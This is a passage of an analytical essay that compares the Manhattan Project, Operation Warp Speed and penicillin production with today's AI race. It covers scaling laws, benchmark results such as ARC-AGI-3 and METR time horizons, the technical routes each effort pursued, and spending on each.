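N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain however large the model, because no model can predict text perfectly. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to use more compute is to increase N and D in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each can grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The second term then shrinks to 68 percent of its old value and the third to 72 percent, so the extra compute removes about 30 percent of the error above E. Another tenfold increase brings the total reduction to about half.

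A company can therefore run small experiments, fit the curve and forecast how far an expensive training run will lower the error. These forecasts give companies some of the help that nuclear physics gave the bomb's planners. But the formula gives only the error in predicting text, and nobody can reliably calculate from it what the model will be able to do. Physicists knew from the critical mass how much uranium they needed for an explosion, but scaling laws don't give an equivalent figure for the compute needed for AGI.

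Prediction error can still be used to measure progress. In December 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its models over time and proposed it as a way to track the pace of progress. Perplexity is the exponential of the error, e^L. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely continuations.

### Benchmarks as targets

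A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it provides both a specification and a test. Companies can also train models on similar tasks by grading their answers. This stage of training, called reinforcement learning, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems from the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5 percent of Tier 4 when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, or 42 of 43 problems, and it later solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved.

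The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version of the original 50-problem Tier 4 set after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. These corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the 2025 model had solved all of them without receiving credit, its true score would still have been below 50 percent.

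Mathematics comes closest to the bomb in having a clear target. An open conjecture specifies exactly what must be proved, and a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, can decisively test whether a proof is correct. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reported in late November 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A proof of this kind is valuable in itself, unlike a benchmark score.

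ARC-AGI-3 aims at something more general. Its tasks are small games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score on each level is the number of actions a skilled human needed divided by the number the AI needed, then squared, with a maximum of 1. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25 percent. ARC Prize planned to stop an AI after five times the human number of actions, when the level would be worth 4 percent, so overall scores below 1 percent mean that the models did not finish most levels.

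| Model | Date | ARC Prize's standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% (as revised in April) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score to a setup that threw away the model's reasoning between actions. OpenAI reported that the score tripled when it kept that reasoning and condensed older material instead of cutting it off. The table shows a nearly fivefold gap, from 7.8 to 38.3 percent, so OpenAI's starting score was presumably higher than ARC Prize's official 7.8 percent. In The Decoder's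 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the test. The standard setup remains the better guide to progress over time, and on it the best score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in about six months.

With either setup, Astra came close to meeting a target designed to measure the gap between AI and AGI. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The scores also do not show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. The news site EconoTimes (October 2026) noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks.

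### METR's time horizons

Other researchers have tried to measure general progress on a single scale. The best-known scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve of its success rate against the time people needed. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, where length means how long people take, not how long the AI works.

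METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. By May 2026 the best model had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks were too short to measure anything longer reliably. Without harder tasks, the test can't reliably show whether a new model is slightly better or much better.

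The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a problem this analysis could not address.

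Each doubling of AI time horizons may also not require the same amount of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If he is right, the models had to improve more in the later stretch than a constant doubling time suggests.

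METR revised its measurements in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

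### Do measurable targets lead to the larger goal?

Optimists can point out that the gains extend to problems the models have not seen. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 software hand-built for one of its games. The model scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7 percent without such software on games that ARC Prize does not publish. If Astra had only memorized solutions, it should have failed on those games.

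But companies can also train for a style of test. ARC-AGI-3's format was public before Anthropic finished Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's results on that test and on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thought these results were consistent with training on similar puzzles, although his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

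AI also performs worse in the workplace than benchmarks suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's trend implies. He attributes the gap to how researchers build benchmarks, since tasks that a computer can grade are usually tidier than real work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged a similar limitation in its study of Anthropic that November, warning that its index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. The blogger thezvi judged OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be smarter but less useful in many ways, though this is only one user's impression.

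*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains why this evidence can't show how close AI is to its goal. One more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark has no fixed meaning. Scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence of progress toward general ability but poor evidence of how far AI still has to go. We also can't calculate time compression for AGI, because the ratio needs a finish date. We could calculate it for a single benchmark, given an estimate of how long the same score would have taken at an ordinary pace.

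The main uncertainty is whether skill at tasks a computer can grade carries over to tasks that need judgment. METR found that its staff had no use for the AI-designed evaluations, which suggests that little has carried over so far, but this is a single result from one kind of task. Repeating the test on later models would show whether their judgment is improving slowly or not at all.

OpenAI's automated researcher would need some skills that are easy to test and others that are not. A computer can check whether its code runs and whether a training method lowers the error. Its choice of which experiments are worth the compute is harder to grade, because a new research direction may take months to show results. A crash program can spend heavily on the first kind of skill and measure the results. For the second, OpenAI has a deadline but no decisive test, and in March 2028 its own staff may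 have to decide whether it has met the target.

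## Did they pursue several technical routes at once, and do AI developers?

When a project has a clear target but no certain way to reach it, its sponsor can pay for several technical routes at once. The bomb, vaccine and penicillin programs all did this, with different results. AI has many well-funded developers, but the largest are following much the same route.

### The bomb's routes, 1942 to 1945

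The bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium, and in 1942 nobody could make a useful amount of either. Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the much more common uranium-238, so engineers had to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can separate it from the uranium because it is a different element, but no one had yet built a working reactor.

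The table lists the five methods under way in May 1942, and a sixth that the project added later.

| Method | How it works | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium gas passes through porous barriers, and lighter molecules get through slightly faster | Became the middle step for uranium |
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter ones turn more sharply | Became the last step for uranium |
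| Centrifuge | Spinning the gas pushes heavier molecules outward | Dropped in spring 1943 |
| Graphite pile | Graphite slows the neutrons in a reactor that makes plutonium | Supplied the plutonium |
| Heavy-water pile | Heavy water slows the neutrons instead | Dropped soon after the centrifuge |
| Thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules gather near the hot wall of a heated column | Rejected early, then became the first step for uranium |

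Gaseous diffusion shows why nobody could be sure of any method. Lighter molecules pass through a barrier at most 0.43 percent faster, so a single stage can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by no more than that. Turning natural uranium into 90 percent uranium-235 would take nearly 1,700 perfect stages in a row, and more in practice because real stages are less efficient.

James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, argued for keeping all five methods. In May 1942 he told Vannevar Bush that they looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could make one six months or a year slower than another. Anyone who dropped two or three might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

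That October, Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate the material needed for one bomb. He expected an error of perhaps 25 or 50 percent, but they told him their figure was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

By the middle of 1943 the Manhattan Project had narrowed its methods to gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and graphite piles. A year later all three were in trouble. Neither uranium process was enriching its material enough, and scientists at Los Alamos had discovered that their preferred bomb would not work with plutonium, which the piles were meant to produce.

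**Thermal diffusion.** The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing this method for the Navy, outside the Manhattan Project. In June 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested to Groves that it could slightly enrich uranium for the other plants. Groves gave an engineering company 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945 engineers had settled on running uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. The thermal plant raised the uranium-235 content only from 0.7 to almost 0.9 percent. But an electromagnetic separator handles a roughly fixed weight of uranium a day, so feed that is a quarter richer yields about a quarter more uranium-235.

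**Implosion.** The laboratory first chose the gun design, which fires one piece of metal into another, because engineers already understood guns. But plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons. If too many do, the reaction starts before the two pieces meet and the bomb fizzles. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor, and its atoms split on their own five times as often as those in earlier samples made in a particle accelerator. By July the laboratory's leaders had concluded that a plutonium gun would not work.

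A small group had been working on implosion since 1943 as a backup. Oppenheimer now reorganized the whole laboratory around it in two weeks. Conventional explosives had to squeeze the plutonium core with almost perfect symmetry, a problem mostly new to his physicists. In case the measurements were wrong, he told Groves on July 18 that for the next month the laboratory would keep the people and equipment it needed to return to the plutonium gun with no more than a month's delay. The implosion design was final around the end of February 1945, and the test followed in July.

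The uranium bomb, which used the gun design, was ready for Hiroshima only three weeks after that test, so the uranium route alone would have produced a first bomb almost as soon. The plutonium route did more to increase the number of bombs than to speed up the first one, since the Hiroshima weapon used most of the country's enriched uranium.

### Combining routes

Earlier economists, including Richard Nelson, had used the atomic bomb project as their example of starting several projects and later picking the best. Lenfle argues that this describes the Manhattan Project only until the summer of 1944. After that, its leaders linked competing processes into a chain, moved staff from one design to another and brought back a method they had rejected. They never chose a single winner, and they used both materials and both bomb designs.

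According to Lenfle, two conditions let the Manhattan Project combine its uranium enrichment processes. The processes all produced the same substance at different concentrations, so one plant's product could be another's raw material. Engineers could not combine uranium and plutonium production in this way, so they had to carry each through to the end. The project also had leaders who could see all the routes and had the authority to move people and money among them.

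Lenfle blames the crisis of 1944 on treating the routes as competitors, which is only partly convincing. The main causes were technical, and the project recovered because alternatives already existed. The larger uranium plants were under construction, a group had spent a year on implosion, and the Navy had kept thermal diffusion going after the Manhattan Project turned it down. The case therefore supports starting several routes early at least as well as it supports not treating them as competitors. It is also only one case, and not every large project works this way. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* contrasts it with Polaris, the US Navy's submarine missile program, which relied on tight control of the design process.

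### The Covid-19 vaccine portfolio

Operation Warp Speed's chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, said in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that on the first day the team chose four vaccine technologies and wanted two vaccines from each, to guard against failure, delay and poor execution. In August 2020 Bloomberg's *Operation Warp Speed Hedges Bets on Different Vaccine Platforms* still reported eight vaccines, but GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that the program ended up announcing support for six, using three technologies.

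All six vaccines target the spike protein, but in different ways. An mRNA vaccine directly delivers the instructions for making the protein, while a viral-vector vaccine carries them inside another virus that cannot reproduce. A protein vaccine contains the spike itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Only the protein method had already produced licensed vaccines, according to GAO.

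| Technology | Companies | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | Emergency authorization, December 11, 2020 |
| mRNA | Moderna | Emergency authorization, December 18, 2020 |
| Viral vector | Janssen | Emergency authorization, February 2021; restricted in 2022 because of rare blood clots |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca | No authorization, although Britain began using it in January 2021 |
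| Protein | Novavax | Emergency authorization, July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | No authorization, after a weak early trial result in older adults |

The fourth technology was a weakened virus that can still multiply in the body. Merck was developing vaccines of this kind but dropped them in January 2021 because the immune response was too weak. PBS's *12 lessons COVID-19 taught us about developing vaccines during a pandemic* (2021) describes Merck as the failure of the vaccine effort and Sanofi as a setback.

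Backing several technologies protected the program against a long delay. If it had backed only the proven protein method, Americans might have waited until July 2022 for a vaccine, nineteen months longer than they did. That figure probably overstates the delay, because the protein vaccines would then have received all of the program's attention. The program also backed two companies for each technology. Each technology produced at least one authorized vaccine, but in two of the three pairs only one company got that far. The failures came from particular doses, trials and factories, and having a second company using the same method helped protect against those.

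In *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues use 2020 estimates for twenty leading vaccine candidates to explain why the choice of technologies mattered even before anyone knew the results. The four most likely to succeed each had a 28.8 percent chance. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 74 percent. But three of them used inactivated virus, and all three would fail if that method did not work against Covid-19. Allowing for that shared risk lowers the chance to 63 percent. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 66 percent, even though the mRNA candidate alone had only a 21.6 percent chance.

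Adding more candidates does not remove the shared risk. In these estimates, backing all twenty gives an 87 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 98 percent if every failure were independent. Part of the shared risk is that no vaccine of any kind would work. Warp Speed could not hedge against that, and it did not hedge its choice of the spike protein as the target either.

D'Souza and colleagues also apply a theory of why private companies crowd into the same approach. Each company considers its own chance of success but tends to ignore how much its entry reduces the gains to others using the same method. Too many companies therefore pick the most promising method, and a sponsor can do more good by supporting a less promising one. Perna (2021), in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, describes a practical limit on how far Warp Speed could support less promising methods. Every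 candidate needed early data and a manufacturing process that could produce over 100 million doses by mid-2021, so speculative ideas that lacked either one could not be selected.

### Natural and synthetic penicillin

OSRD's medical committee pursued two ways of producing penicillin, growing it from mold and making it chemically. According to Gross and Sampat, its leaders expected the synthetic version to be cheaper and easier to produce in quantity. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture worked on synthesis. Several of the companies had already started, so the committee gave out token contracts with no money attached, mainly to make them share results and license their patents to one another. Bush acknowledged that synthesis might make the mold program obsolete, but he thought the need was too important to neglect either method.

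Some scientists promised a synthetic drug within months. They could not work out how to assemble the molecule, and the government ended the program once mold production had succeeded. John Sheehan, a chemist at MIT, synthesized a form of penicillin in 1957. The wartime research still helped chemists modify natural penicillin into new drugs in the 1950s.

Meanwhile the search for a synthetic drug may have discouraged companies from building mold plants, which its success would have made worthless. Suppose a plant costs K, earns V if synthesis fails and earns nothing if it succeeds, and the chance that it succeeds is q. Building pays only if

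(1 − q) × V > K

If the plant would earn one and a half times its cost, a company should not build it once it thinks synthesis has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. The chemists' optimism could therefore have discouraged construction, even though they were wrong.

The evidence that this happened is limited. Gross and Sampat take the claim from one historian and say only that the prospect "allegedly" slowed investment. Companies had other reasons to hesitate, including fear that the mold would contaminate their other products. Output also rose so quickly from 1943 that any delay must have come early.

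### What the leading AI companies share

The vaccine program distinguished technologies from companies, and that distinction is also useful for AI. Two companies are on the same technical route if a single scientific setback would stop both. By that test, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are mostly on one route.

The AI developers all build their large language models on the transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer updates its representation of each word based on how relevant the other words are to it. It can do this for a whole passage at once, which suits the chips that AI companies buy. The companies train these models first on text prediction and then with reinforcement learning, and they expect more compute to improve both stages. They differ in their data, in how they divide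 a model into specialized parts and in many details they keep private, but a problem with text prediction or transformers would affect them all.

This route has changed. In late 2024 several news organizations reported that ever larger text-prediction training runs were producing smaller gains than developers had hoped. OpenAI had already released o1 that September, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek published a similar method with its R1 model in January 2025, and the other companies soon had reasoning models too.

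Reinforcement learning came from a separate line of research on games. In 2016 it helped AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best Go players. Developers could combine it with language models, because it can start from a network that already predicts text. Engineers at Oak Ridge similarly turned rival processes into successive steps. Having many similar AI companies also speeds progress, since each can adopt the others' discoveries within months.

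### Who is funding something different?

Yann LeCun is the best-known critic of the shared route. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, and led AI research at Meta for years before leaving at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed building AI around a world model, a component that predicts how the system's surroundings will change and what its actions will do. The system could then plan by testing actions in the model before taking them.

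LeCun's networks predict a compressed description of what comes next in a scene, which can leave out details like the movement of leaves. A model that tried to predict every pixel of a video would spend much of its capacity on such details. Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of this data used the model to pick up and place unfamiliar objects, and succeeded 65 to 80 percent of the time.

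LeCun has two main arguments against relying on language models. The first is that text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world works, which he concludes from the fact that a four-year-old has taken in roughly as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text. The second is that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each word and cannot recover, the chance that an answer of n words stays right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37 percent after 1,000 words and less than 0.01 percent after 10,000.

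The argument about errors has become less convincing. It assumes that mistakes are permanent, but reasoning models often detect their mistakes and try something else. Models now complete software tasks that take people many hours, which would be nearly impossible if errors accumulated according to the formula. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also count against the claim that such systems cannot learn how a new environment behaves. The argument about data is stronger, because robots still struggle in kitchens and factories, which are far more complex than those games.

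Several other companies are also departing from the shared approach. The amounts in the table are single funding rounds that the companies announced.

| Company | What it does differently | Funding round |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Learns world models, largely from video and other sensory data | $1.03 billion, March 2026 |
| World Labs | Builds models of three-dimensional space | $1 billion, February 2026 |
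| Ineffable Intelligence | Learns mainly from its own experience through reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion, April 2026 |
| Liquid AI | Replaces parts of the transformer with other kinds of network | $250 million, December 2024 |
| Inception | Drafts a whole passage and refines it, instead of writing one word after another | $50 million, November 2025 |

These rounds add up to about $3.4 billion, less than a tenth of the $40 billion OpenAI announced in a single round in March 2025. The total leaves out some money for other approaches. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, but it has not published its method. Large companies also work on alternatives. Google DeepMind has built world models as well as language models, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said about half its effort goes into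 scaling and half into new ideas.

These alternatives share some technology with the main route. V-JEPA 2 and Inception's models both use transformers, and nearly every company in the table trains neural networks on the same kinds of chips. If transformers had a basic flaw, some of the alternatives would fail too.

### Does a crowd hedge against a dead end?

Adding similar companies does little to protect against the failure of the route they share, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the shared route can reach AGI, and that if it can, each company has a 50 percent chance of getting there within some period. With five companies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 68 percent. A sixth similar company raises it by 1 percentage point, and adding more can never raise it above 70 percent. An independent route with only a 20 percent chance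 of success would raise it by 6 points. If the shared route works, the extra companies would still help reach AGI sooner, because some will be quicker than others and all of them copy what succeeds.

The market does not seem to correct this crowding by itself. Klinger and colleagues found in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020) that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing, and that work involving private companies was less varied and more influential than academic work. Their study predates most of the investment in AI. The findings fit the theory that D'Souza and colleagues use, although companies might also be crowding onto one route because they have correctly identified it as the best.

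There is little sign so far that rival methods are discouraging investment in AI, as synthetic penicillin may have done in its field. A new method that needed far less compute could make data centers less valuable. Investors briefly feared this in January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap models helped cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion in a day. The big companies went on to spend more, and a company building world models would need many of the same chips.

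Some leaders of the top companies think that pursuing other routes is unnecessary because the one they share is already sufficient. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has long argued that progress depends on a few ingredients, such as compute, good data, long training and a goal that keeps rewarding improvement, and that clever new methods matter much less. If they are right, money spent on other routes is mostly wasted, and having more companies on the shared route will bring AGI sooner.

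In a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath has come since then, so the respondents might answer differently now. Their answers also depend on what counts as a current approach. Someone who said in 2023 that text prediction alone would not be enough could claim to have been right, but the companies solved that problem by adding reinforcement learning and carried on.

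The shared route may therefore only need to be good enough to help researchers find the next addition. Language models already write much of the code for AI experiments, which makes unusual ideas easier to test, but it is less clear whether they can identify which ideas are worth testing. If the route stalls, the delay will depend on how developed the alternatives are. Los Alamos could switch to implosion in two weeks because its own staff had worked on it for a year, and it still needed another year to build the bomb. A company whose language models stopped improving could move its chips to world models just as quickly, but nobody has yet trained a world model with close to the compute used for a leading language model.

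## How much did they spend, and does AI already have more?

Paying for several approaches at once is one way to trade money for speed. The fast projects are also known for spending freely in other ways, but their budgets ranged from tens of millions of dollars to billions.

### What the programs cost

The atomic bomb is usually said to have cost $2 billion, and Ord gives a more exact figure of $1.83 billion. American consumer prices have risen about 18-fold since 1945, so the bomb cost roughly $33 billion in today's money. The table adjusts the other programs' costs in the same way, multiplying Apollo's by about 10 and Warp Speed's by about 1.25. The last column shows each total as a share of one year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced that year.

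| Program | Cost at the time | In today's money | Total as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | $1.83 billion | $33 billion | 0.8% |
| Apollo moon program, 1960–73 | About $26 billion | About $250 billion | 3% |
| Radar research at MIT | About $130 million | $2.3 billion | 0.06% |
| Radar equipment for the military | Over $3 billion | Over $54 billion | 1.3% |
| Penicillin plants | About $30 million | $0.5 billion | 0.01% |
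| Operation Warp Speed | Over $10 billion | Over $12 billion | 0.05% |

Radar research was inexpensive, but the military then bought so much equipment that radar as a whole cost more than the bomb.

Penicillin was by far the cheapest. Its plants cost about a sixtieth as much as the bomb, and the government paid only about $8 million of the plants' cost. The figure leaves out research and what the military paid for the drug. Companies could use fairly ordinary equipment and cheap ingredients. In 1943 Pfizer bought a disused ice factory in Brooklyn, and about six months later it was growing mold there in fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks. Once researchers knew how to grow the mold in bulk, multiplying the output took little money.

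AI companies are still spending, so the best comparison is with each program's most expensive year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that Manhattan Project spending peaked in 1944 at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $0.9 billion, which was half the project's total cost. NASA reached about 0.8 percent in the 1960s, although Apollo was only part of its budget. Berg and Ho calculate that the same shares of the American economy in 2025 would be $122 billion for the Manhattan Project and $244 billion for NASA. They use these figures to estimate how much compute a national AI project could buy.

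These figures are much higher than the inflation-adjusted costs because the economy has grown faster than prices. Share of GDP is the better measure of effort because it shows how much of a country's output went to the program.

### What the money bought

In November 1942 the Manhattan Project's leaders decided to skip the pilot stage for gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and graphite piles. Engineers normally build a small pilot plant first because mistakes are cheaper to fix there. The project still built some pilot plants but did not wait for their results.

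The chemical company DuPont began designing the plutonium reactors for Hanford, Washington, in early 1943. A test reactor at Oak Ridge did not start up until that November, when builders were already working on the first full-size reactor. If DuPont had waited for the test reactor before starting its designs, it would have lost most of a year.

DuPont also paid for a margin of error. Physicists calculated that each Hanford reactor needed about 1,500 fuel tubes, but the company's engineers added about 500 more. When the first reactor started in September 1944, it soon lost power because fission was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The test reactor had run at too low a power to reveal the problem. The engineers overcame it by loading uranium into the extra tubes, which they could not easily have added later.

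The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which cost about $500 million, was a bigger gamble. Builders were putting it up in 1943, before anyone had made a good enough porous barrier for it. In January 1944 Groves switched to a new kind of barrier, and workers had to strip and re-equip the Illinois factory that was preparing to make the old one. The project lost some machinery but did not have to start the main plant over.

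Operation Warp Speed took a similar gamble by paying for factories and doses while the vaccine trials were still running. The first large contracts for its six vaccines were worth nearly $11 billion. Up to $3.3 billion of that was for the AstraZeneca and Sanofi vaccines, which the FDA never authorized.

GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, seven weeks after the first authorization. A company that had waited for authorization before starting production would have had hardly any.

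The money at risk was small compared with the value of having vaccines sooner. Covid-19 killed more than 90,000 Americans in January 2021 alone, and US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million. If having doses a month sooner prevented even one in fifty of those deaths, the benefit was $18 billion, more than the value of the six contracts combined.

### AI companies' capital expenditure

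Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure, chiefly data centers and the chips inside them. Compared with Berg and Ho's figures, that is

- 725 ÷ 122 = 5.9 times the Manhattan Project's peak year
- 725 ÷ 244 = 3.0 times NASA's

The four companies therefore planned to spend about 2.4 percent of American GDP in one year. Their forecasts barely changed after they reported third-quarter results in October. The table gives the figures that the analyst Fitzgerald compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

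| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's July forecast had been $5 billion higher. The company cut it because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, far more than the bomb's scaled figure for a whole year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts 2026 spending by five companies at up to $828 billion. The credit rating agency Moody's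 expects five large cloud companies and CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.

AI companies also build at risk. Anthropic buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026), before it knows what its models will be able to do or how many customers will want them. But AI companies face less technical risk than the Manhattan Project did. A plutonium reactor was of little use if the plutonium bomb failed, whereas AI chips can train or run many different models. The larger risk is that customers won't pay enough to cover the cost.

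### How much pays for research?

Only part of the $725 billion goes into making AI more capable, and some of it is not for AI at all. In the third quarter, Amazon spent $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in capital expenditure on its cloud division and the rest on its other businesses, including warehouses and deliveries. The companies also build data centers in many countries and rent much of the capacity to customers who are not developing AI models.

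No single developer controls most of the chips either. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Developers' own accounts are a better guide to research spending. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from the cloud companies, so adding their bills to the $725 billion would count some spending on data centers twice. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which he says the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, including $19.2 billion for research and development.

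The next table compares the two companies' spending on compute for research with their spending on serving customers. OpenAI's figures include only payments to Microsoft, its main supplier. Anthropic's figures come from its IPO prospectus, and Tom's Hardware estimated the split.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $16.6 billion | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
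| Training, research and internal use | $10.6 billion (64%) | At least $1.20 billion (52%) | At least $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Serving paying customers | $6.0 billion (36%) | At most $1.02 billion (44%) | At most $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access | Not separate | At most $0.12 billion | At most $0.64 billion |

Both companies spend about two-thirds of their compute money on research and internal use. Only a small part of the research share pays for the final training runs of released models, a pattern Epoch AI found at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research.

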